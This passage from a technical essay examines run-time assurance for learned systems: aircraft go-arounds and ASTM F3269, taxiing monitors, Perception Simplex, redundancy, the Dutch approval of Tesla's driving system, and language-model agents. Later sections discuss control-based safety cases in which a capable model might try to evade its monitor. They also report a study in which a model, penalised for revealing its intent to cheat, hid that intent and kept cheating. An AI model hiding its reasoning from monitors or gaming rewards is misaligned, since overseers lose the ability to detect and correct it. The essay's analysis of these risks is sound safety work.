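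The landing system's natural fallback is an automatic go-around, which applies thrust, raises the nose and holds the wings level. It can rely on inertial sensors and needs no estimate of where the runway is.

An aircraft flying at 140 knots down a 3° path descends at about 3.8 m/s, so at 200 ft it is 16 seconds from the ground. If it keeps descending at rate v for t seconds and then accelerates upwards at a, it loses a height of

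vt + v²/(2a)

before it starts to climb. With an upward acceleration of 1 m/s², the losses are:

| Descent rate | 3 seconds' delay | 8 seconds' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 m/s (normal) | 61 ft | 123 ft |
| 8 m/s (a wrong estimate has steepened the descent) | 184 ft | 315 ft |

From 200 ft on a normal descent, the aircraft clears the ground by at least 77 ft after a delay of either three or eight seconds. On a steep descent, it barely clears the ground after three seconds and hits it after eight. The recoverable set therefore depends on height, descent rate and the speed of the monitor. The logic also has to assume the worst descent the network could cause during the delay, unless a separate limit on the autopilot's commands rules it out.

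At 50 ft, an aircraft will touch the ground even in a normal go-around. That may be tolerable if it is over the runway and aligned with it, but not if a wrong estimate has taken it over the grass. Only four seconds remain before touchdown, too few for a large sideways correction. The recoverable set has shrunk to states close to the centreline, and an error that was harmless at 200 ft may now put the aircraft outside it.

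A go-around also only postpones the landing, so an aircraft that has climbed away is in R only if it has fuel and another way to land, such as a radio beam, a pilot who can see the runway, or a second airport with better weather. A car can usually stop, so its fallback can be simpler.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

Aviation has an industry standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call F3269. Its term for the approach is run-time assurance. The standard treats the network as a "complex function" that needs no assurance of its own, and surrounds it with assured components: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. Its main demands are these:

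- **Assurance level.** The safety assessment determines how rigorously the applicant must develop the assured components. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain that if the complex function's task calls for DAL A, all of these components need DAL A.
- **Coverage.** At every point where the complex function operates, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. The applicant must fill any gap or prohibit operation there.
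- **Margin.** The monitor switches at a threshold derived from the safe limits, early enough for recovery. If the system exceeds the limits themselves, the whole arrangement has failed.
- **Data.** The assured components may not use unassured data directly. The input manager must first condition the data and check them for consistency.

This appeals to manufacturers because they could improve the network after certification without repeating much of the approval. However, ASTM acknowledged that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions.

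The go-around would probably meet the requirement for a recovery function, but the monitor is a problem. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images missed about half of the network's errors, so they would leave gaps over much of the approach. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that the switching decision may require reasoning under uncertainty, perhaps by a learned component. In that case, assuring the protective arrangement is at least as hard as assuring the function it protects.

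Some recovery functions are crude. In one of the standard's examples, a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center ends its flight if it leaves the permitted area. That is acceptable for a drone over unpopulated land, but an airliner could not use such a function.

### Collision avoidance with a known scene

Simplex works best when the switching logic has reliable inputs. In 2021, Damour and colleagues, including Airbus engineers, proposed a hybrid version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu that determines in advance where to rely on the networks. They divide the inputs into boxes, and a verifier checks whether the network's advisories in each box are ones the original table would permit. The aircraft uses the network where the proof succeeds and the table everywhere else.

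This fallback is the original system, so it performs just as well. The aircraft switches to it by comparing the measured inputs with stored limits, and does not have to detect network errors in flight. However, the fallback takes up memory. If the proof succeeded for 90 per cent of a 2 GB table, the aircraft would still have to store the other 200 MB. The proof also shows only that the network agrees with the table, so any unsafe advice in the table remains.

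*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a different design, by Collins Aerospace, in which a network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around an intruding aircraft. A selector predicts both routes and the intruder's path, checks the separation, and chooses a plan. The team tried the design with a deliberately defective network. The selector can make this comparison because the intruder, unlike a runway or a pedestrian, broadcasts its position by radio.

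### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A monitor for a controller checks whether a command is safe in the present state. If it relies on a network's estimate of that state and the estimate is wrong, it may approve a dangerous command. For example, if the aircraft is 20 m to the right of the centreline but the network places it on the centreline, a check based on the network's estimate will find the aircraft well inside the recoverable set.

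The monitor therefore needs an independent source of information about the true scene, and any uncertainty in that information reduces how far the system can deviate before the monitor must intervene. An aircraft whose main wheels are 4 m either side of its centreline has 18.5 m to spare on each side of a 45 m runway. If the monitor uses a satellite receiver with a guaranteed error of at most 10 m, it must intervene whenever the receiver shows an offset above 8.5 m, even though the aircraft may be on the centreline.

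Collins tried this approach with Boeing's taxiing network, TaxiNet. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required it to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the sideways error independently of the network:

1. The preferred monitor adds up velocity measurements from a satellite receiver.
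2. A conventional image-processing program looks for the painted line. It takes over if the satellite estimate is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects that estimate's drift.
3. An inertial monitor adds up accelerations when neither of the others is available.

Without the corrections, a constant sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s would use up the whole 1.5 m in 15 seconds. The system uses the best available estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, and commands it to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

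To produce errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both demonstrations and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the mechanism works on gross errors the team chose, but the demonstrations do not measure how often the monitors miss errors or stop the aircraft needlessly. The image-processing monitor also needs a view of the line, so glare could disable it along with the network. More fundamentally, Cofer questions whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

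### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the monitor's task by limiting it to detecting whether something is ahead and how far away it is, which is the information a car needs to avoid a collision. Because the detector does not classify objects, it cannot lose track of one through reclassification, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

Their safety layer uses a conventional algorithm on data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a vertical stack of rotating lasers. In each direction, the algorithm calculates the slope between neighbouring points, from the bottom up. On a level road the slope is about zero. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

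This rule is simple enough to prove when detection must succeed. If two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope goes from 0° to 90° in two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more. Because the beams spread out, an obstacle has to be taller to be certain of detection at a greater distance. That relation gives a guaranteed detection range for each height, and the range gives a speed limit. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the braking deceleration and L the computing delay, the highest safe speed is

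v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The limit for the simulated car was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), given a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 s and the rear of a saloon car as the obstacle. The stopping distance at that speed is only 21 m, although the lidar's range is 100 m. The measured worst-case computing time for the detector and fault handling together was closer to 0.05 s, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s.

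While the car is driving, the safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those the network reports, and brakes if the network has missed one that the car could hit. Bansal and colleagues tested the safety layer's detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to one vehicle that the detector had split in two, leaving no real misses. Even if all 7,565 obstacles were independent, this result would only bound the miss rate at about 0.04 per cent. The actual bound is looser because many are the same vehicles in successive frames, so the proof is stronger evidence than the test, within its assumptions.

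A simulation study of 2,400 runs compared the car's normal driving, immediate braking, and the full system with the network's detections suppressed. Below the speed limit, the full system had the same outcomes as immediate braking. Above it, more cars crashed.

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, in air clear enough for the lidar. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. For the simulated car, this would reduce the safe speed to about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in fog, and the car would have to detect how poor the visibility was. The Tempe crash would also have been outside the guarantee, because the pedestrian was crossing the road and the car was travelling at 19.7 m/s (71 km/h).

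### Letting the assured channel use learned outputs

Perception Simplex can also stop for obstacles that are not in the way. It has no information about lanes, so it may treat a parked car in the next lane as a threat. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the network's lane estimates to decide how strongly to react. The safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those farther away.

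Safety standards normally forbid an assured component to rely on an unassured one. The paper's argument for an exception depends on how data flow through the system:

- The safety layer may use a learned output if neither that output nor obstacle detection feeds the other. The paper puts lane detection in this group.
- It may not use an output that feeds obstacle detection, because one fault could then mislead both the network and its guard.
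- The proof does not cover outputs that depend on obstacle detection, so the design excludes them too.

Under the first rule, the old guarantee still holds, so the car avoids the collision if only obstacle detection fails. A second link runs from the safety layer to the planner. Before braking, the safety layer can use it to report the obstacle and request a new route, which it accepts only if the route passes a safety check. This link requires that the check never approves an unsafe action, that the car starts in the recoverable set, and that a safe fallback action always exists in that set.

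| Simulated test, with the obstacle hidden from the network | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs that finished the route | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The second link, tested in another simulator, let the car finish 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. These gains are useful, but the obstacles were stationary, and the main tests took place in clear daylight without traffic. The researchers also assumed that lane detection was correct and did not test both links in one system.

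If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the new design is more dangerous than Perception Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but under their formula it can be large. Suppose a lane fault directly causes an unsafe outcome with probability 0.1 and misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5, while a missed obstacle causes an unsafe outcome with probability 0.9. When both functions fail, the probability of an unsafe outcome is 10 per cent with Perception Simplex, 51 per cent with the new design, and 91 per cent with no safety layer. The extra risk therefore depends heavily on how often both fail together. In the tests, one end-to-end network produced both outputs from the same sensors, so low sun could spoil both even if neither output feeds the other.

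### Redundancy and shared failures

A redundant system has several channels, none of which is good enough alone, so its safety depends on their not failing together. This differs from Simplex, where safety depends only on the assured channel.

Suppose a car has two perception channels and brakes if either reports an obstacle, so an accident requires both to miss it. If each channel misses a dangerous obstacle with probability 10⁻⁴ per hour and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Failures with a common cause, such as fog, affect both channels at once, so the multiplication does not apply to them.

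| Share of each channel's failures that also affect the other | Probability that both fail, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ |

If the two channels share 1 per cent of their misses, the system's miss rate is a hundred times higher than the product of their individual rates. Braking when either channel reports a hazard also combines their false alarms, so this redundancy reduces misses but increases unnecessary braking.

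Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, bases its case for driverless cars on multiplying the failure rates of two perception channels. One channel uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar. Each produces its own model of the surroundings, and Mobileye argues that it can validate them separately. By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour directly takes 300 million failure-free hours, while demonstrating 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 30,000 for each channel, which one fleet could collect for both at once.

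The argument has some physical basis. Low sun blinds a camera without affecting radar, and a metal sign that confuses radar is easy to see in an image. Mobileye's researchers also recognised in 2017 that exact independence was unrealistic, so they allowed the joint failure probability to exceed the product of the individual probabilities by a factor c. In the example with 1 per cent shared failures, c is about 100.

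It is hard to show that c is small. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of one channel's failures coincide with the other's, a team needs to observe about 300 failures with no coincidence, which takes three million hours of driving. Supporting a joint rate of 10⁻⁸ requires a shared portion of about one in 10,000. Showing that takes 30,000 such failures, or 300 million hours, the same amount of testing that the separation was supposed to avoid. Mobileye's reduction in testing therefore depends on an engineering argument that the channels are independent, which road data cannot practically confirm.

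Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. In a experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence decision. The students worked separately, and the programs were individually reliable. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as independence would predict, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Several versions can still be more reliable than one, but the gain is smaller than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

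Two networks can find the same images difficult, so multiplying their error rates can understate how often both fail. Suppose 1 per cent of images are hard, and each network is wrong on half of those, independently of the other, and right on all the rest. Each has an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and the product of the two rates is 0.0025 per cent. But both networks are wrong on 0.25 per cent of images, a hundred times as many, even though neither influences the other.

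*Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the errors of image networks and people, image by image. Networks with quite different designs tended to fail on the same images, while the overlap between networks and people was little more than chance. A second network is therefore a poor fallback for the first, and another kind of sensor or a pilot looking out of the window is a better one. When Boeing (2025) tested automated taxiing with a small Cessna, it kept pilots on the flight deck with their hands mostly off the controls.

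Using a different sensor does not remove every common cause of failure. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar. Two channels may also learn from labels made by the same people, or follow the same incomplete requirements. If the requirements omit temporary runways, for example, both channels may accurately guide the aircraft to a closed runway.

### The price of a weak fallback

When a fallback cannot complete the task, every false alarm forces the system to abandon it. If a monitor wrongly rejects the network on 1 per cent of approaches, a fleet making 4,000 landings a day will fly 40 unnecessary go-arounds a day. Each one burns fuel, disrupts other traffic and carries some risk. Suppose the fallback prevents one accident per million approaches. If an unnecessary go-around had a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, the go-arounds would on average cause as many accidents as the fallback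 prevents.

Operators respond to the risk of false alarms by weakening the protection. Uber delayed its car's emergency braking for this reason. If an airline relaxes a threshold after a month of needless go-arounds, the new threshold may not match the one in the safety analysis.

Designers can add intermediate steps, as Collins did with its command to slow down. A landing system could switch to a radio beam and continue the approach, and go around only if the beam was unavailable too. But a beam and autopilot good enough to finish the landing are already an assured landing system. The camera network therefore adds little at runways that have one, and would be most useful at runways that don't, where the go-around is the only automatic fallback.

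## What carries over to larger learned systems

A runway detector outputs a set of points in an image, a surveyor can establish where those points should be, and the aircraft can climb away if the detector gives no answer. Two larger kinds of learned system lack most of these advantages. The first is an end-to-end driving network, which takes in camera images and outputs steering, braking and acceleration. The second is a general-purpose language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. When it works as an agent, it also issues commands to other software, reads the results and chooses its next step.

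The table lists what each kind of evidence required to work for the runway detector and how far the larger systems meet those requirements.

| Evidence | What it relied on | End-to-end driving | Language model as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated domain | A few measurable limits | Most roads in most weather | Almost any request in words |
| Coverage | A short list of conditions | A long list, with road users who react | No agreed list |
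| Failure probability | A correct answer for each image | Countable events, such as crashes | Often no agreed correct answer, and users choose the inputs |
| Proof | A small network or a numerical error limit | Possible for limits on commands | Possible for the software around the model |
| Monitor | An independent position estimate | Needs a second view of the scene | Often needs another model |
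| Fallback | A go-around that needs no camera | An attentive driver or a safe stop | Stopping, if earlier actions are reversible |

### From camera to steering

Testers can check an estimate of a runway corner's position against the true position, but a steering command has no single correct value to check against. A driver behind a parked van, for example, may wait or pull out, and both can be safe. Testers therefore have to judge whole manoeuvres, whose outcomes depend partly on what other people do. This lets them directly count the events that matter in a safety assessment, such as crashes and missed red lights, so they don't have to convert an error rate per image into a failure rate per journey.

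Losing the intermediate estimate matters more, because several safeguards use it. A Kalman filter compares a measured position with a predicted one, and Perception Simplex compares the network's list of obstacles with its own. If the network outputs only commands, a guard has to check independently whether the commanded path is clear. Developers can train the network to output a list of obstacles as well, but its steering might not depend on that list.

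Conventional code can still cap how sharply the car steers or brakes, and engineers can prove that the cap holds. But a cap loose enough to allow an emergency swerve also allows a swerve into oncoming traffic.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) a provisional type approval on 10 April 2026. The system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road, and does not require hands on the wheel. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), describes it as an end-to-end system that operates as a single entity. Traficom says some of the approval's exemptions exist because current rules do not fully apply to such a design.

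UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for driver assistance. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), an RDW presentation that does not name Tesla, gives two reasons why an end-to-end network may not meet all of them. Holding the network to specific limits is sometimes impractical, and traditional tests suit it poorly because they rely on repeatability.

Article 39 of the European Union's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain which rules the technology conflicts with, describe measures that make it at least as safe as those rules would, and present test results that prove it. RDW then defines each exemption and checks the evidence with its own tests on tracks and public roads. It also assesses the simulation tools and audits the manufacturer's safety management.

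RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* outlines the evidence. The assessment took more than 18 months and included over 3,000 hours of testing and more than 1,000 test runs. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with FSD Supervised, and compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not. Its data experts independently reviewed Tesla's statistics.

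Driving 1.8 million km is enough to find frequent problems, but not to measure rare ones. By the rule of three, covering that distance without a given type of crash would show only that such crashes happen less than once in 600,000 km. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven another 24 million km with the system "without any relevant incidents", though RDW does not define "relevant". Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles (about 443 million km) without a death to show that a system matches American drivers' death rate. At the pace of the first two months, the Dutch cars would need more than three years to cover that distance, and Tesla would probably change the software several times before then.

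The comparison between cars with and without the system also depends on who was driving. In Finland, Tesla's own drivers have carried out the trials. If Tesla's drivers also drove the test cars in RDW's comparison, some of the difference may be due to more careful drivers.

In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it called it "at least as safe", which is all that Article 39 requires. Both times it gave the strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. Its claim therefore applies to the driver and the network working together, and does not establish how often the car would crash with the network driving alone.

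Outsiders cannot check the figures, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with RDW that it is not allowed to publish. Within a week of the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, asked for the evidence. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) also asks whether RDW had considered the American investigation into camera impairment. RDW says the American and European versions of the software are not directly comparable, so results from American roads, good or bad, do not automatically apply to the European version.

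In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister declined to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW denied that Tesla's data were misleading (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*). RDW said it relied on European driving data, which answers part of the criticism, but only publishing the comparison would settle the matter.

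About a dozen EU countries have recognised the Dutch approval, and all 27 are due to vote on it on 15 December 2026. EU approval requires votes from at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population. France, an early critic, will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Jakobi (2026) writes in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the national approvals will lapse after six months if the vote fails. If the vote succeeds, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could also use the technology.

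### The driver as fallback

Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". In terms of the Simplex architecture, the driver is the fallback channel, so the car must stay in states from which the driver can still recover.

Traficom, Finland's transport agency, doubts that drivers can always correct the system's errors in time. Tesla warns in its manual of sudden, unexpected manoeuvres, and a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first grasp it when it may already be turning. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is travelling at 100 km/h in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide when the network turns it 3° towards the next lane. The car moves sideways at about 1.5 m/s and crosses the line in about 0.6 seconds. Few drivers could react in that time, so most would have to anticipate the error.

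A better network can also make the driver less attentive. If the network makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km and the driver catches 99 per cent of them, one gets through every million km. If the network improves tenfold but the driver now catches only 90 per cent, one still gets through every million km. ETSC asked RDW how it had assessed over-reliance during weeks or months of use. A test programme with alert drivers cannot measure this over-reliance.

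Regulators have responded by narrowing what the system may do. The original version let drivers set a speed up to 50 per cent above the detected limit, partly to work around a performance insufficiency (the system sometimes misread limits), but this also allowed deliberate speeding. Tesla has since cut the margin to 10 per cent, tightened driver monitoring, required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. None of these changes requires anyone to understand the network's weights. According to Jakobi, however, a Commission letter says that all parties still consider further technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release.

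### A language model acting as an agent

An agent also works in a closed loop. Each command changes what the model reads next, so an early mistake can affect every later step, much as a wrong offset estimate steers an aircraft to new viewpoints.

Instruments can check whether an aircraft is within its six pose ranges. A company can state that its agent only books travel, but no instrument measures whether a request is about travel. Covering the range of possible requests is also difficult. A handful of parameters generate much of the variation that matters in runway images, but nobody has a comparable list for requests in ordinary language.

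A failure probability requires a stable distribution of inputs, but some users of larger learned systems will search for inputs that cause failures. Suppose one request in ten million makes an agent reveal a password. Three million random tests would have a 74 per cent chance of finding no such request, in which case the developer would report a failure rate below one in a million. An attacker who discovers the request can send it every time. The same test result means more for a runway detector, because fog and low sun occur regardless of the network's weaknesses.

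Formal proof of a larger learned system fails before computing time becomes the obstacle, because nobody can write down the set of acceptable answers. Engineers can still prove properties of the software around the model. If a separate program holds the bank credentials and rejects payments above €100, they can prove that no payment will exceed that limit, whatever the model requests. That proof does not show that a €90 payment goes to the right person.

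Simplex requires that the fallback be able to recover from every possible result, and this condition carries over best. An agent could therefore edit backed-up files or draft an email without approval, but would need approval to send the email. Stopping the agent is not always a safe fallback, since it may be halfway through moving a database.

### EASA's boundary for general models

EASA's Proposed Issue 3 covers AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that, under the proposal, artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do any task, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". Large language models are in scope, and applicants may use off-the-shelf ones with strict limits on criticality and careful performance evaluation. Whether a system is in scope therefore depends more on its application than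 on its type of network.

The limits on criticality make sense because an applicant who buys a model usually cannot inspect its training data, which learning assurance depends on. EASA has not yet included this guidance in its proposed rules. The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

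EASA's research on language models is at an early stage. Its September 2026 conference included a session on research into language models and reinforcement learning, Ryan reported. At an earlier EASA event, Lufthansa presented its investigation of a language-model troubleshooting assistant. Neither amounts to an accepted method for certifying a language model in a safety-critical role.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for limiting reliance

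In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who specialize in critical systems, compare AI safety frameworks with the engineering of systems such as flight controls. They worry that developers draw the system boundary too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories for predicting how a model will behave. They add that critical systems require confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that the methods used for everyday systems do not scale to that level.

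The most serious of these problems is the lack of a theory relating tested cases to untested ones. Engineers can test a brake at several speeds and draw conclusions about the speeds in between, because the physics of braking relates them. A model's good answers to 10,000 questions support much weaker conclusions about the next question, because there is no comparable theory of which questions are alike.

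In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assuring a critical component requires nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for learned components. They therefore prefer to trust the learned part as little as possible and to guard it with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered. They accept that this is often only partly possible, because a guard on a car must also perceive the road, and perception usually requires learning. When the guard needs learning too, they suggest diverse components, several layers of defence and very narrow operating domains.

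This seems right for any action that conventional software can limit, such as a payment. It helps less when the danger is in what a text means. A guard program can check an email's recipient, but to detect dangerously wrong medical advice in the email, it would need roughly the same ability it was supposed to check.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Other researchers try to build an argument about the model itself. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, identify the premises of classical safety cases that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, undermine:

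- Developers specify what a classical system does before building it, but discover many of a model's capabilities only after training.
- Testers often have no stable set of correct answers, so they compare the model with people or with an older system that nobody formally certified.
- The owner of an application may depend on another company's model, which can change without notice after the assessment.

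Lee and colleagues respond with reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and with safety cases that developers update as new results arrive. They apply the approach to an AI system that evaluates government tenders. One of their patterns is for arguing that a new system adds only an acceptable amount of risk compared with what it replaces. Article 39 also requires a comparison. The Tesla case shows that the main difficulty is choosing a fair baseline and publishing enough for others to check it.

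Another common argument is inability, the claim that a model cannot do a particular harmful thing. Suppose testers ask a model to break into 30 computer systems and it fails every time. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail all 30 times in about one test out of five, yet an attacker who made 20 independent attempts with it would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The test also provides little evidence about what the model could do with better tools or instructions.

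An inability argument, which holds that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, fails once the model is capable enough to cause one. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues propose that developers then argue that external controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one, or that the model is trustworthy despite its abilities. The argument from control resembles run-time assurance in aircraft, but the monitor's task is harder because a capable model might try to evade it.

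Lee and colleagues want safety cases to combine deduction with statistical reasoning and inference to the best explanation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue instead that the steps should be deductive and that their writers should explicitly consider counterclaims. A deductive step from the 30 failed attempts to "the model cannot do this" would need the further premise that the tests drew out the model's full ability. Stating that premise gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge, but having evidence for it matters more than the choice of logic.

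### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity might contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Some interpretability tools translate this activity into text that a person or another program can read, and a developer could use such a tool to monitor a model while it works. Large networks have proved difficult to explain completely, and many researchers now pursue practical uses like this one.

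Like the scope monitor in the runway experiment, a monitor of this kind takes its input from the model it checks, so the same cause can make both fail. The translation into text may also be wrong, and often no known correct translation exists to compare it with.

Training a model against a monitor of its internal activity could also teach it to evade the monitor. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw a similar effect when they penalised a model for revealing an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. Until developers can measure how many harmful actions internal monitors miss, these monitors are better used as an additional safeguard than as a reason to relax the others.

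### Certificates, published frameworks and audits

European type approval places the burden of proof on the manufacturer before customers use the product, and gives the authority continuing powers afterward. RDW now requires monthly rather than annual reports on Tesla's system, assesses how software updates affect the exemptions, and can impose measures on the manufacturer. ETSC adds that authorities should investigate crashes as aviation investigators do and publish the findings, because a software failure in one car can affect every car with the same software.

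Developers of frontier models instead publish safety frameworks that set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe the protections they will apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored the frameworks of 12 companies. For assurance against loss of control of a model, OpenAI scored highest at 30 per cent, and nine companies scored 10 per cent or less. No company gave evidence that its assurance measures met its own thresholds. The scores are based on the published frameworks, so a company's practice could be better or worse, and companies may have revised their frameworks since.

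Audits could provide the missing check. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* proposes AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a sceptical outsider can place in an audit's conclusions, given the auditor's access, evidence and methods. Unlike aviation's development assurance levels, they rate the audit rather than the developer's work. An audit with full access could therefore earn a high level even if it finds that the company has done too little.

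The Dutch authority could withhold approval until it was satisfied, but the public cannot read most of its evidence. A company that publishes its own framework also decides how much evidence is enough, though anyone can read the framework. An audit after release can correct that, but only after the model has been in use.

### Narrow functions and slow change

A critic of this approach can argue that aviation's methods work because an aircraft function is narrow and changes slowly. Engineers spend years gathering evidence for one version, which then flies for decades. Developers would replace a general-purpose model, and users would find new uses for it, before anyone could gather comparable evidence about it.

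The usual reply is that a company can narrow the deployment of a general model by freezing one version, connecting it to a few tools and giving it a single job. EASA (2026) takes a similar approach to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

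Freezing the model version prevents unannounced changes, if the supplier allows it. Restricting an agent's tools limits the harm it can do. Neither measure narrows the range of text the model might read or write. A maintenance assistant could still retrieve a document that contains a misleading instruction and give a fluent but wrong answer.

The reply therefore depends mostly on whether people verify the model's output. If a mechanic uses an assistant to find the relevant page of a manual and then follows the manual, a wrong suggestion wastes some time. If the assistant recommends which part to replace, and the mechanic lacks the time or information to check, the organisation is relying on the model. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so an assessor would have to observe whether mechanics catch wrong suggestions, including after months in which nearly all the suggestions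 have been right.
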